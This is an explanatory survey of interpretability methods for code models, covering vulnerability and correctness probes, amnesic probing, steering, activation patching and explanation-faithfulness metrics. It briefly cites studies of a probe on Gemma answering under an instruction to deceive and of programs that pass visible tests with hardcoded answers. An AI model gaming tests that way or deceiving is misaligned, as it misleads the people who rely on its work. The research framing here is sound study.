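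High selectivity doesn't rule out surface cues. A probe for "comparison operator" can succeed by recognising the token `<=` without using context. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* warns that the repetitive syntax of code can inflate probe accuracy in this way. Simple baselines help to check for this, such as a probe on the token embeddings before the first layer or a classifier given only the program's length.

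The same problem affects more abstract labels. Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell types of weakness apart, using only vulnerable functions. The median ROC-AUC was 87.7, where guessing gives 50, and they conclude that the models represent what the code does with high fidelity. But a probe could separate many types by topic, because code that builds a database query contains different words from code that copies memory. The probes did much worse on similar types of memory error, with ROC-AUCs between 58 and 72.

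### Probes for vulnerable code

Melo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether hidden states distinguish vulnerable C functions from safe ones. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their largest analysis of real commits covered 4,101 pairs, each a function before and after a security fix, but most of the detailed results come from a set of 1,618 pairs.

The direction from the average hidden state of safe functions to that of vulnerable ones ordered 87–88% of pairs correctly across most layers. But a linear probe that classified functions one at a time reached a ROC-AUC of only 64.8, and a small nonlinear probe did no better.

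Both results can be true because a fix usually changes the hidden state much less than switching to a different function does. Suppose one function scores 5.1 before its fix and 5.0 after, while another scores 2.1 before and 2.0 after. The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but no threshold can separate vulnerable from safe code, because the first function still scores 5.0 when repaired and the second scores only 2.1 when vulnerable. Such a probe could help with code review, where both versions are available, but not with the C function on its own.

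Melo and colleagues keep both versions in a pair on the same side of the train-test split. The two versions are near-duplicates with opposite labels, so if they were separated, a probe that memorised one could misclassify the other. Near-duplicates across training and test data normally inflate a probe's score instead, because they tend to have the same label.

Vulnerable functions were also about 20% longer on average in the main dataset. After the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that length could predict, each model's best ROC-AUC was still 64–66. This control covers only single functions, so it doesn't show how much length contributes to the ordering of pairs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also partly track whether code comes from before or after a commit. Testing this would require many pairs from harmless changes such as refactoring, and they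 found too few for C.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared probes of models' hidden states with the models' answers. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions with four types of weakness, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. On other functions from the same dataset, the probes were correct 72–77% of the time, while the models' yes/no answers were correct 49–52% of the time.

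To control for duplicated code, Wiryadi kept each project entirely in either the training or the test data. This stops a probe from recognising a project's style, though a function copied between projects could still appear in both.

A harder test used 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from training, each fixed by a change to one function. The table shows how often each method gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the fixed one. The three "Asked" columns use the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the function was vulnerable.

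| Model | Asked directly | Asked with examples | Asked to reason first | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8% | 44.5% | 57.8% | **61.2%** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% | **66.2%** |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6% | 35.4% | 44.7% | **60.8%** |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6% | 45.6% | 53.1% | **66.9%** |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% | **63.4%** |

The probe did better in every comparison, but its lead over prompts that asked for reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The models' written verdicts were even less useful than their probabilities, because the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases.

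Wiryadi concludes that the hidden states carry a signal that prompting misses. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled vulnerabilities, while the prompts contained few examples or none. When asked directly, DeepSeek-Coder rated the repaired version as more likely to be vulnerable in about two thirds of the pairs it answered, perhaps because security fixes add code that looks security-related. Its output therefore did contain a signal, and reversing its answers would have done slightly better than the probe.

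These results suggest that a probe is unlikely to detect the weakness in the C function. Wiryadi's preliminary probes performed at chance on the types of weakness found mainly in C and C++, for reasons that remain unclear. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trained a probe for each type of weakness and found that out-of-bounds reads, the type in the C function, were hard to detect and no easier in larger models.

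### Probes for correct code

Other researchers have looked in hidden states for a signal of whether generated code will pass its tests. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama-7B assigned a higher probability to a program that wrongly loops over the odd positions than to the correct program, and asking the model how confident it was didn't help either. A probe on its hidden states ranked the correct program higher.

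One study built a probe from pairs of correct and failing programs for the same task, then used it to choose among several programs that a model had written. On HumanEval, this raised the success rate by 21.3% on average compared with taking a single program, while RankEF, a model trained to rank programs, raised it by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, the probe raised it by 51.1%, but choosing at random gave a gain of 32.5%, so only part of the improvement came from the probe.

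Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then tested how much such results depend on how researchers build the probe. The probe had to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%. On BigCodeBench, the original settings scored 40–43% across four models. The best settings, which used the difference between the two averages and averaged the hidden states over the program, scored 71–77%. But on HumanEval, the last token's hidden state usually worked better than the average over the program.

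The original method takes the difference between the hidden states of the correct and failing programs in each pair, subtracts the mean difference, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. If the differences are always taken in the same order, subtracting their mean could remove the part that reflects correctness. In the extreme case where correctness shifts every pair by the same vector, nothing remains. This may be one reason why the difference between the average hidden states of correct and failing programs worked better.

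The training data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Across all settings, the probe averaged 52% accuracy when trained on other BigCodeBench tasks, 35% when trained on a different benchmark, and 22% when trained on synthetic tasks.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of programs, each made up of a correct solution and a faulty copy with one detail changed, such as a comparison operator. They expected these cleaner pairs to help. On BigCodeBench, the probe told unseen solutions from their faulty copies in 83.3% of cases, but it chose correctly among independently written programs in only 19.6%. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised the second figure to 32.9%, still far below the 56.7% for probes trained on ordinary failing programs. Rewriting the faulty copies, for example with new variable names, made almost no difference.

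A probe that distinguishes `i <= n` from `i < n` in otherwise identical functions may be useless for judging a function written from scratch. The researchers conclude that detecting a small fault and judging an independently written program are different abilities.

In the ordinary pairs, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and a language model wrote the failing one, so the probe could partly learn to recognise who wrote the code. This can't explain all of the probe's results, because the 2025 probe also helped to choose among programs that all came from a model.

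Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, compared a probe with classifiers that use only the finished code, such as CodeBERT. The probe's accuracy was up to 20% higher, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information beyond the code itself. Their data contain ten generated programs for each task, so all the programs for one task need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe could predict success by identifying a task that the model nearly always solves, without detecting whether the program is correct.

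Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this problem by using one program per task. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the program would pass. On 444 tasks with Qwen3-4B, it reached a ROC-AUC of 88.1. Predicting from prompt length alone gave 65.7, and the probe still reached 84.2 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

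Since no code exists at that point, the probe can't have detected a bug in it. It probably detects task difficulty, because the dataset ranges from easy to hard and the control covers only length. Output was also capped at 1,024 tokens, so tasks that need long solutions may have failed for that reason. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the same position to predict whether the generated code will be both functional and secure, with a separate probe for each model, language and type of weakness. This narrows the differences between tasks that a single probe could exploit.

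### Clusters and answers in words

Probes can only find properties that someone thought to label. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* instead uses k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to sort the tokens of 30,000 code snippets into 350 clusters per layer based on their hidden states. A language model then names each cluster from its tokens and some example code. The example code is important because an early version without it labelled `<` an opening bracket.

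In 328 of the 350 clusters from CodeBERT's last layer, at least 90% of the tokens shared a syntactic label. But the clusters covered only half of the available labels. Some clusters reflected spelling, such as one with the variable names `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. The researchers removed very frequent tokens, including `int` and the semicolon, because they produced large, uninformative groups.

Clusters can also be too coarse to explain a bug. One cluster contained comparison operators such as `<`, `==` and `!=`. If it also contained `<=`, the label "comparison operator" would fit both the faulty C function and the repaired one.

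Decoders such as LatentQA and activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in words. An analyst could ask, "Does the check allow i to equal n?" without first training a probe for that property. But a decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe, so it might recover the program's text from the hidden states and compute the answer itself, even if the original model never did. A useful control would be to give the decoder only the token embeddings, which contain the text but none of the original model's later computation. If it answered just as well, its answers would be no evidence that the original model had computed anything about the bounds check.

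## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A code model can hold information about a bug in its hidden states and never use it. Suppose one layer of the vulnerability detector has hidden states with two entries. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the array access can fall out of bounds and 0 otherwise. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if a parameter has the name `buf` and 0 otherwise. The later layers compute the raw score for "vulnerable" from the second entry alone:

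$$\text{score} = 4h_2 - 2$$

A probe with the weights (1, 0) reads $h_1$ and detects every out-of-bounds access. The faulty C function has the hidden state (1, 1) and a score of 2. Changing `<=` to `<` moves the state to (0, 1), which changes the probe's output but leaves the score at 2. Renaming `buf` moves the state to (1, 0), which lowers the score to −2 but doesn't change the probe's output.

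Real detectors could easily carry unused information, because developers usually build them by fine-tuning a model that first learned to predict text, and that task may have required information that detection doesn't. Researchers can't look up which entries of the hidden state the output depends on, so they intervene by changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output.

### Removing a direction

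One intervention removes whatever the probe reads. If $w$ holds the probe's weights, the projection

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

makes $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe can no longer tell programs apart. In the example it turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The score stays at 2, which correctly suggests that the detector doesn't use $h_1$.

The test fails if the probe learns a direction that wrongly mixes out-of-bounds information with information about the name. Suppose most of the probe's training functions with a parameter called `buf` were vulnerable, so the probe learned the weights (0.8, 0.6). Removing this direction turns (1, 1) into (−0.12, 0.16), and the score falls from 2 to −1.36. The score falls because the projection damaged the detector's information about the name, but it looks as if the detector relied on the out-of-bounds information.

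Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a systematic test. After a single projection, a new probe can often still predict the property from other directions. They therefore train a probe, project out its directions, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. They use two controls. In the first, they remove the same number of random directions. In the second, they give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its output layer, to see whether losing the property explains the drop in performance.

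They applied this to BERT's last layer on English text. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at about 94%. That accuracy was so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, compared with 90% when random directions were removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal.

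An unchanged output shows only that the later computation doesn't depend on the information in that form. BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Later layers can also recover the removed information, because the projections delete only information that a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

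A large drop can also mislead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. The original procedure needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations. BERT's hidden states have only 768 entries, so little information of any kind can have survived. Mean projection needed 41 projections. For each label, it removes the direction between the average hidden state with that label and the average of the rest. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

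| Property removed | Original procedure | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | **4.7%** | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | **4.9%** | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, random removal lowered accuracy more than the original procedure did, so the drop is not evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection and LEACE pass the control in all three rows. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property, yet it left accuracy at 86.8% for grammatical relations. The estimated drop in accuracy from removing that property is therefore 85, 15 or 7 percentage points, depending on the method. It would be unwise to report such a number as a measure of how much a model relies on a property.

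A property with two values, such as "out of bounds", is an easier case because mean projection removes only one direction. But neither study tested a code model.

### Which part of the direction matters

Even a single direction can combine several things. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

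$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e, \qquad w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is on the current input, and $e$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The second equation splits the probe's reading into a contribution from each feature.

The main experiment concerns English statements. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had to answer "True" or "False" after an instruction to deceive, and a probe separated true from false statements with a ROC-AUC of 98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and again by the gradient of the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state:

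| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | **17.6%** | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Features that align well with the probe mostly affected the probe itself, which supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so Gemma's output depends on something along it. The most effective set of features also came from the probe, through a learned selection that took into account how active each feature was, which alignment alone ignores. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 contributes 0.6.

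A changed answer also doesn't show that the features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. The features push Gemma towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a code probe for Qwen3-8B. The probe separates correct programs from programs that pass the visible tests with hardcoded answers. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's reading, and the other 74% was in the error $e$. Removing the 50 most important features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the real hidden state. The researchers were right to stop there, because this autoencoder misses most of what the code probe reads. The result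 doesn't show whether Qwen3 uses that information when it writes code.

### Adding a direction

The analyst can also push the hidden state along a direction $d$ instead of removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Researchers call this steering, a term they also use for the changes to attention weights described earlier, but this method changes the hidden state. If the model uses the property, a moderate positive $\alpha$ should move the output one way, a negative $\alpha$ should move it the other way, and a random direction of the same length should have much less effect. In the two-entry example, adding (1, 0) does not change the score, while adding (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 2.4 because it also changes the entry for the name.

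Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2b that were active at the end of a Python programming prompt and related to whether the model's program would pass its tests. The feature that best predicted failure had an F1 score of 0.82. It flagged 98.5% of the failing programs, and about 70% of the programs it flagged did fail. But flagging every program would give about the same F1 score if the overall failure rate was also about 70%.

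The steering experiment used different features, which were active more often for one kind of program than the other. It therefore doesn't test whether Gemma uses the features that predict failure. Adding the "correct" feature with $\alpha = 29$ fixed 4.0% of the failing programs and broke 14.7% of the working ones. Adding the "incorrect" feature required $\alpha = 287$, and at that strength Gemma repeated the digit 8. A control feature at the same strength also ruined the output, so this result is not evidence about errors in code. The hidden states were probably far from any that Gemma normally produces.

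Tahimic and Cheng also changed Gemma's weights so that it could no longer write the "correct" direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for the control feature, and they conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the broken outputs were often comments or empty strings, so Gemma may need the direction to start writing code at all. "Correctness" would then be a misleading name for it.

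Steering worked better on a narrower task. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, made behaviour-preserving edits to programs until code models predicted the wrong type annotation. Adding a suitable vector to the models' hidden states restored the correct annotation. Vectors computed from Python also corrected errors in TypeScript, and vice versa, so they can't depend entirely on one language's syntax. The result shows that the models respond to these vectors, but not whether the original errors arose because something similar was missing.

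### Replacing a hidden state

Activation patching avoids choosing a strength, because it takes the replacement from a real run. Suppose the detector scores the faulty C function $x$ at 0.92 and the repaired function $x'$ at 0.15. The analyst runs $x'$ and saves its hidden states, then runs $x$ but replaces the state at one layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

$$h_{\ell,i}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,i}(x'), \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{F(x) - F_{\text{patched}}}{F(x) - F(x')}$$

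If patching the closing bracket of `buf[i]` in layer 8 lowers the output to 0.30, the effect is 0.62/0.77, or 81%. This is good evidence that the difference between `<=` and `<` reaches the output through that state.

The reverse experiment runs the model on the repaired function and inserts a state from its run on the faulty one. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) describes this design, which measures how much restoring one state brings back the original output. The two experiments can disagree when information is redundant. If either of two states is enough to produce the label "vulnerable", replacing one of them in the faulty run leaves the label unchanged, but inserting one into the repaired run restores it.

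Patching can test claims about particular positions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies models that write rhyming couplets in English. Probes can decode information about upcoming words from the hidden states, but patching the state at the line break had little effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. These models continued to depend on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from that word to the line break around layer 30.

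The replacement state can come from another program, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists zeros, an average over many inputs, and a state from a run with noise. Zeros and averages may be states the model never produces. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* warns that when the damaged run contains noise, a restored state may help mainly by making the input less strange. Using two valid programs is safer, but it can still create an impossible combination of states, such as the state at `<=` from the faulty function with the state at the bracket from the repaired one.

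To test only what a probe reads, the analyst can swap the component along one direction $u$ of length 1 and keep everything else:

$$h' = h + \big(u \cdot h(x') - u \cdot h(x)\big)\,u$$

This test depends on having the right direction. In the two-entry example, the faulty function has the state (1, 1) and the repaired one has (0, 1). Swapping along (0.8, 0.6) gives (0.36, 0.52), a state that neither program produces, and the score falls from 2 to 0.08. Replacing the whole state gives (0, 1) and correctly leaves the score at 2.

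### From an input token to the output

Patching becomes an attribution method when the two inputs differ in one token and the analyst repeats the replacement at every layer and position. Suppose a detector reads from left to right and takes its label from the closing brace. The effects of changing `<=` to `<` might look like this:

| Layer patched | `<=` on line 2 | `]` on line 3 | Closing brace |
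|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | **100%** | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 4 | **70%** | 35% | 0% |
| Layer 8 | 10% | **80%** | 15% |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0% | 0% | **100%** |

The result in the first row is certain because only the operator's embedding differs, which is the same as editing the program. The result in the last row is also certain because the label comes from that state. The rows between them are useful because they suggest that information about the operator went to the array access on line 3 before it reached the label, a route that a heat map of the input can't show.

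Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, traced a real route of this kind. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs in a tiny artificial language. Each line sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, except the last, which names the variable whose value the model must give. In a program with the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the answer for `z` is 8. The trained model answered over 99.9% of unseen programs correctly.

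Wu and colleagues changed the `8` to another digit and patched the resulting states into the original run. The digit's influence moved from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the question. But when the answer was on line 1, its influence often went straight to the end of the question in the first layer. They interpret this as a shortcut that the model learned early in training and kept. The shortcut also explains why accuracy on such programs fell sharply when they were much shorter or longer than those in training.

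The same experiments show that a poor probe result can mislead. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the values of all variables in at most 8.9% of cases, so the model doesn't seem to keep a complete table there, but it still had the values it needed in other positions. Wu and colleagues used a linear classifier to find ten components that predicted the digit on the right-hand side of a line. Swapping only those components changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, which is strong evidence that the model used what the classifier read.

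A patching table explains only the difference between two programs. The name `buf` is the same in both versions of the C function, so it gets no credit, however much the detector relies on it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of sequential reasoning, addresses this by changing each input position in a separate experiment. Doing this for the C function's 31 tokens in a 12-layer model that processes tokens from left to right would take 5,952 patched runs, even without patching positions before the changed token.

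Single patches also miss joint effects. In programs that needed four steps to find the answer, Wu and colleagues could not trace the value past the second step, although the model answered almost all programs correctly. Several states may have carried the value together. As Arora and colleagues point out, a complete account would have to cover every combination of components, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, as it does for exact Shapley values. A route also shows where information went, but not what the layers computed from it. The 80% at the closing bracket would be the same whether the detector had compared `i` with the array's length or had only checked that `<=` came before an array access.

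### Program states in a grid world

To find out whether a model computes what a program does, researchers need programs whose every step they know. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five commands for moving forward, turning left or right, and putting down or picking up a marker. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands, each preceded by five pairs of grids from before and after the program runs. The grids between commands never appear in the training data. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

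Jin and Rinard executed the model's partial program as the model wrote it, and trained probes to predict the robot's current direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Their main measure, the geometric mean of the three accuracies, reached 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a small two-layer network. It rose as the model got better at writing correct programs.

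The hidden states might contain only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and the probe could have learned to execute those commands itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. In one version they swapped left and right turns, and in another they reassigned all five commands. For example, a robot facing north that receives "turn right, move" normally ends up one square east, but with the turns swapped it ends up one square west. They kept the model and its hidden states unchanged and trained new probes to predict the robot's state under the new meanings. If the hidden states held only the starting grid and the commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

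| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | **63.2%** | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | **79.1%** | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | **82.3%** | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the model stores only a list of commands. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five commands turn the robot after the reassignment, compared with two in the real language. The robot's direction may therefore be harder to work out even from a perfect list. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because the number of turns stays the same, but the gap is then only 1.7 points for the strongest probe. Jin and Rinard expected the gap to be smaller for this swap, since the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one and a probe can learn to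 reflect it.

The final grids in the prompt could also explain the gap, because they show where the robot ends up under the real meanings. A hidden state that combined this destination with a list of commands would favour the real meanings without tracking the robot step by step. The gap's growth as the model learned to write correct programs fits this explanation too, because the destination predicts the robot's path only when the program is correct.

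Jin and Rinard also report that the hidden states predict the robot's future states. Their strongest probe scored 77.3% two commands ahead, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumes the current state won't change. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and the baseline 83.9%. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the true current state, but the evidence for planning is still weak.

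None of these results shows that the model uses the robot's state to choose its next command. Jin and Rinard changed the language's meaning but not the model's hidden states. The close link between probe accuracy and correct programs during training is suggestive, but two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. Jin and Rinard contrast their method with that of Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who used probes to edit a model's internal record of an Othello board and found that its next moves fitted the edited board.

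A similar test would suit Karel well. One could take the component that encodes "facing west" from one run, patch it into a run in which the robot faces east, and check whether the model then writes the commands a west-facing robot would need. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), which continues Jin and Rinard's line of work, argues that programs suit this kind of research because their exact semantics determine what a probe should find. Those semantics would also make the patched model's output easy to check, since one can run the program from the altered state.

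## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

Intervening on hidden states takes too much work when comparing many attribution methods on thousands of programs, so researchers mostly use two easier measures. Both involve deleting tokens from the input and recording how far the model's output falls.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English-language datasets, gave the two measures their standard form. Let $F(x)$ be the probability of the label the model predicts for the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest:

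$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good, though some papers reverse its sign. The two metrics are graded versions of the tests in *WheaCha* for whether a snippet is necessary and sufficient.

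Suppose two methods explain why the detector gave the faulty C function a score of 0.92. One ranks the comparison on line 2 highest, and the other ranks names highest. The table uses the top three tokens from each method, and its outputs are invented.

| Top three tokens | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i`, `<=`, `n` (line 2) | 0.38 | **0.54** | 0.30 | 0.62 |
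| `get`, `buf`, `buf` | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.81 | **0.11** |

The comparison scores better on comprehensiveness, and the names score better on sufficiency. Edits that keep the code valid could help show which is the better explanation. Suppose the detector outputs 0.90 for the repaired function, with `<` on line 2, and 0.12 when someone renames `buf` to `list` throughout. The names are then the better explanation, and comprehensiveness was misleading. Deleting the comparison leaves `if ()` and deleting the names leaves `return [i];`, neither of which compiles, so the detector may just react more strongly to an empty condition than to a missing array name.

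Results also depend on how many tokens are deleted. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid relying on a single cutoff. For the C function, the 50% cutoff deletes 15 or 16 of the 31 tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods that highlight single tokens with methods that highlight longer spans, and adjusts the cutoffs so that each method changes the same number of tokens. Code needs the same adjustment, because a method that highlights whole lines could pick the signature, and deleting its 14 tokens would probably lower the output more than deleting any three.

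A third measure, infidelity, uses the scores themselves. If $\phi$ holds the attribution scores and $I$ marks the tokens to delete, then $\phi \cdot I$ is the sum of the deleted tokens' scores, and infidelity is the average squared error of that sum as a prediction of the drop:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Doubling every score changes infidelity but leaves the other two measures alone, because they depend only on the ranking.

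Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, but they don't conclude that only one measure is right. The general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation should tell people about the model, which comparisons are relevant, and how to combine them, so whoever picks a measure has to justify these choices for the use at hand. For example, a developer has a reason to use sufficiency to find out what code can trigger a false alarm on its own, or comprehensiveness to find out what the output would lose without a piece of code, provided that the rest is still a program.

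### Testing masking methods with masks

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated by hiding tokens and rerunning the model. Many of the attributions they are used to evaluate, including LIME's, are calculated the same way. In the experiments by DeYoung and colleagues, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the best sufficiency on six. The table shows two of the datasets. Movies consists of film reviews averaging 774 tokens. In e-SNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are related, and the inputs average 16 tokens.

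| Scores from | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | **0.187** | **0.093** | **0.437** | **0.389** |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME may well be the most faithful of these methods. But it would also have an advantage if the model responded to masked text in some peculiar way, because LIME learns from that response, and doing so raises its scores on these measures. In an extreme case, a method could try all 4,495 sets of three tokens in the C function and report the set whose deletion lowers the output most. No method could score higher on comprehensiveness for three tokens, even if the tokens were brackets and the detector was reacting to the broken syntax.

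The circularity can also arise across papers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects explanations, uses LIME and KernelSHAP partly because such methods do well on faithfulness tests, and then measures faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Tests of gradient methods can be circular too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and any method that satisfies completeness passes automatically.

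Some evidence supports the two measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites a comparison by Chan and colleagues in which both were better than four other measures at identifying the more faithful explanation, and both took little compute. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, that comparison tested how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above a random one. This is easier than ranking two serious methods.

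Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the measures depend on inputs that the model never receives in normal use. They put a text classifier inside a wrapper, along with a second network that detects whether an input is an ordinary text, the highlighted tokens alone or a text with those tokens removed. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. The wrapper outputs full confidence in the predicted label for the highlighted tokens alone and zero confidence for texts without them.

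On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy or its explanations of ordinary reviews. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The experiment shows that a high score needn't reflect anything about how the model handles real inputs. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because nobody builds detectors like this on purpose. Detecting masked inputs would be even easier for code, because a parser could spot most masked programs without a second network.

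### CoScoreX and six other explainers on code

Few researchers have compared attribution methods for code on equal terms. A review in *Explainable AI for Software Engineering* found a lack of standard evaluation metrics. Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) make one of the few direct comparisons in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, presented at the EASE software engineering conference. They consider existing explainers often unstable or inconsistent on code and propose their own method, CoScoreX. It scores each token by combining its semantic neighbourhood with information from the opposite class, which for a vulnerability detector would be "safe".

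The CoScoreX evaluation compared the method with six established explainers on four transformer models, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To check that differences between methods weren't due to a few favorable inputs, it used a Wilcoxon test, which compares two methods on the same inputs, and a Friedman test, which compares several at once. It also included dominance analyses, which generally measure how often one method outscores another.

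Roy and colleagues report that CoScoreX was competitive, though this doesn't mean it beat every other method, and that its results were stable across models and tasks. It did particularly well on sufficiency, finding small sets of tokens that preserved the prediction. The reported stability concerns scores on the two measures, and a method can have a steady average score while highlighting different tokens after a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable.

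The researchers concede that CoScoreX depends on the quality of its embeddings, that their datasets were homogeneous, and that masking-based measures are limited in scope. The homogeneous data weaken the finding of consistency across tasks, since similar datasets would tend to produce similar results. The limits of masking affect all seven methods. A sufficiency test on code feeds the model fragments like `get buf buf`. A significance test can show that one method reliably does better on such fragments, but not that the fragments are a sensible test.

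### Comparison with random tokens

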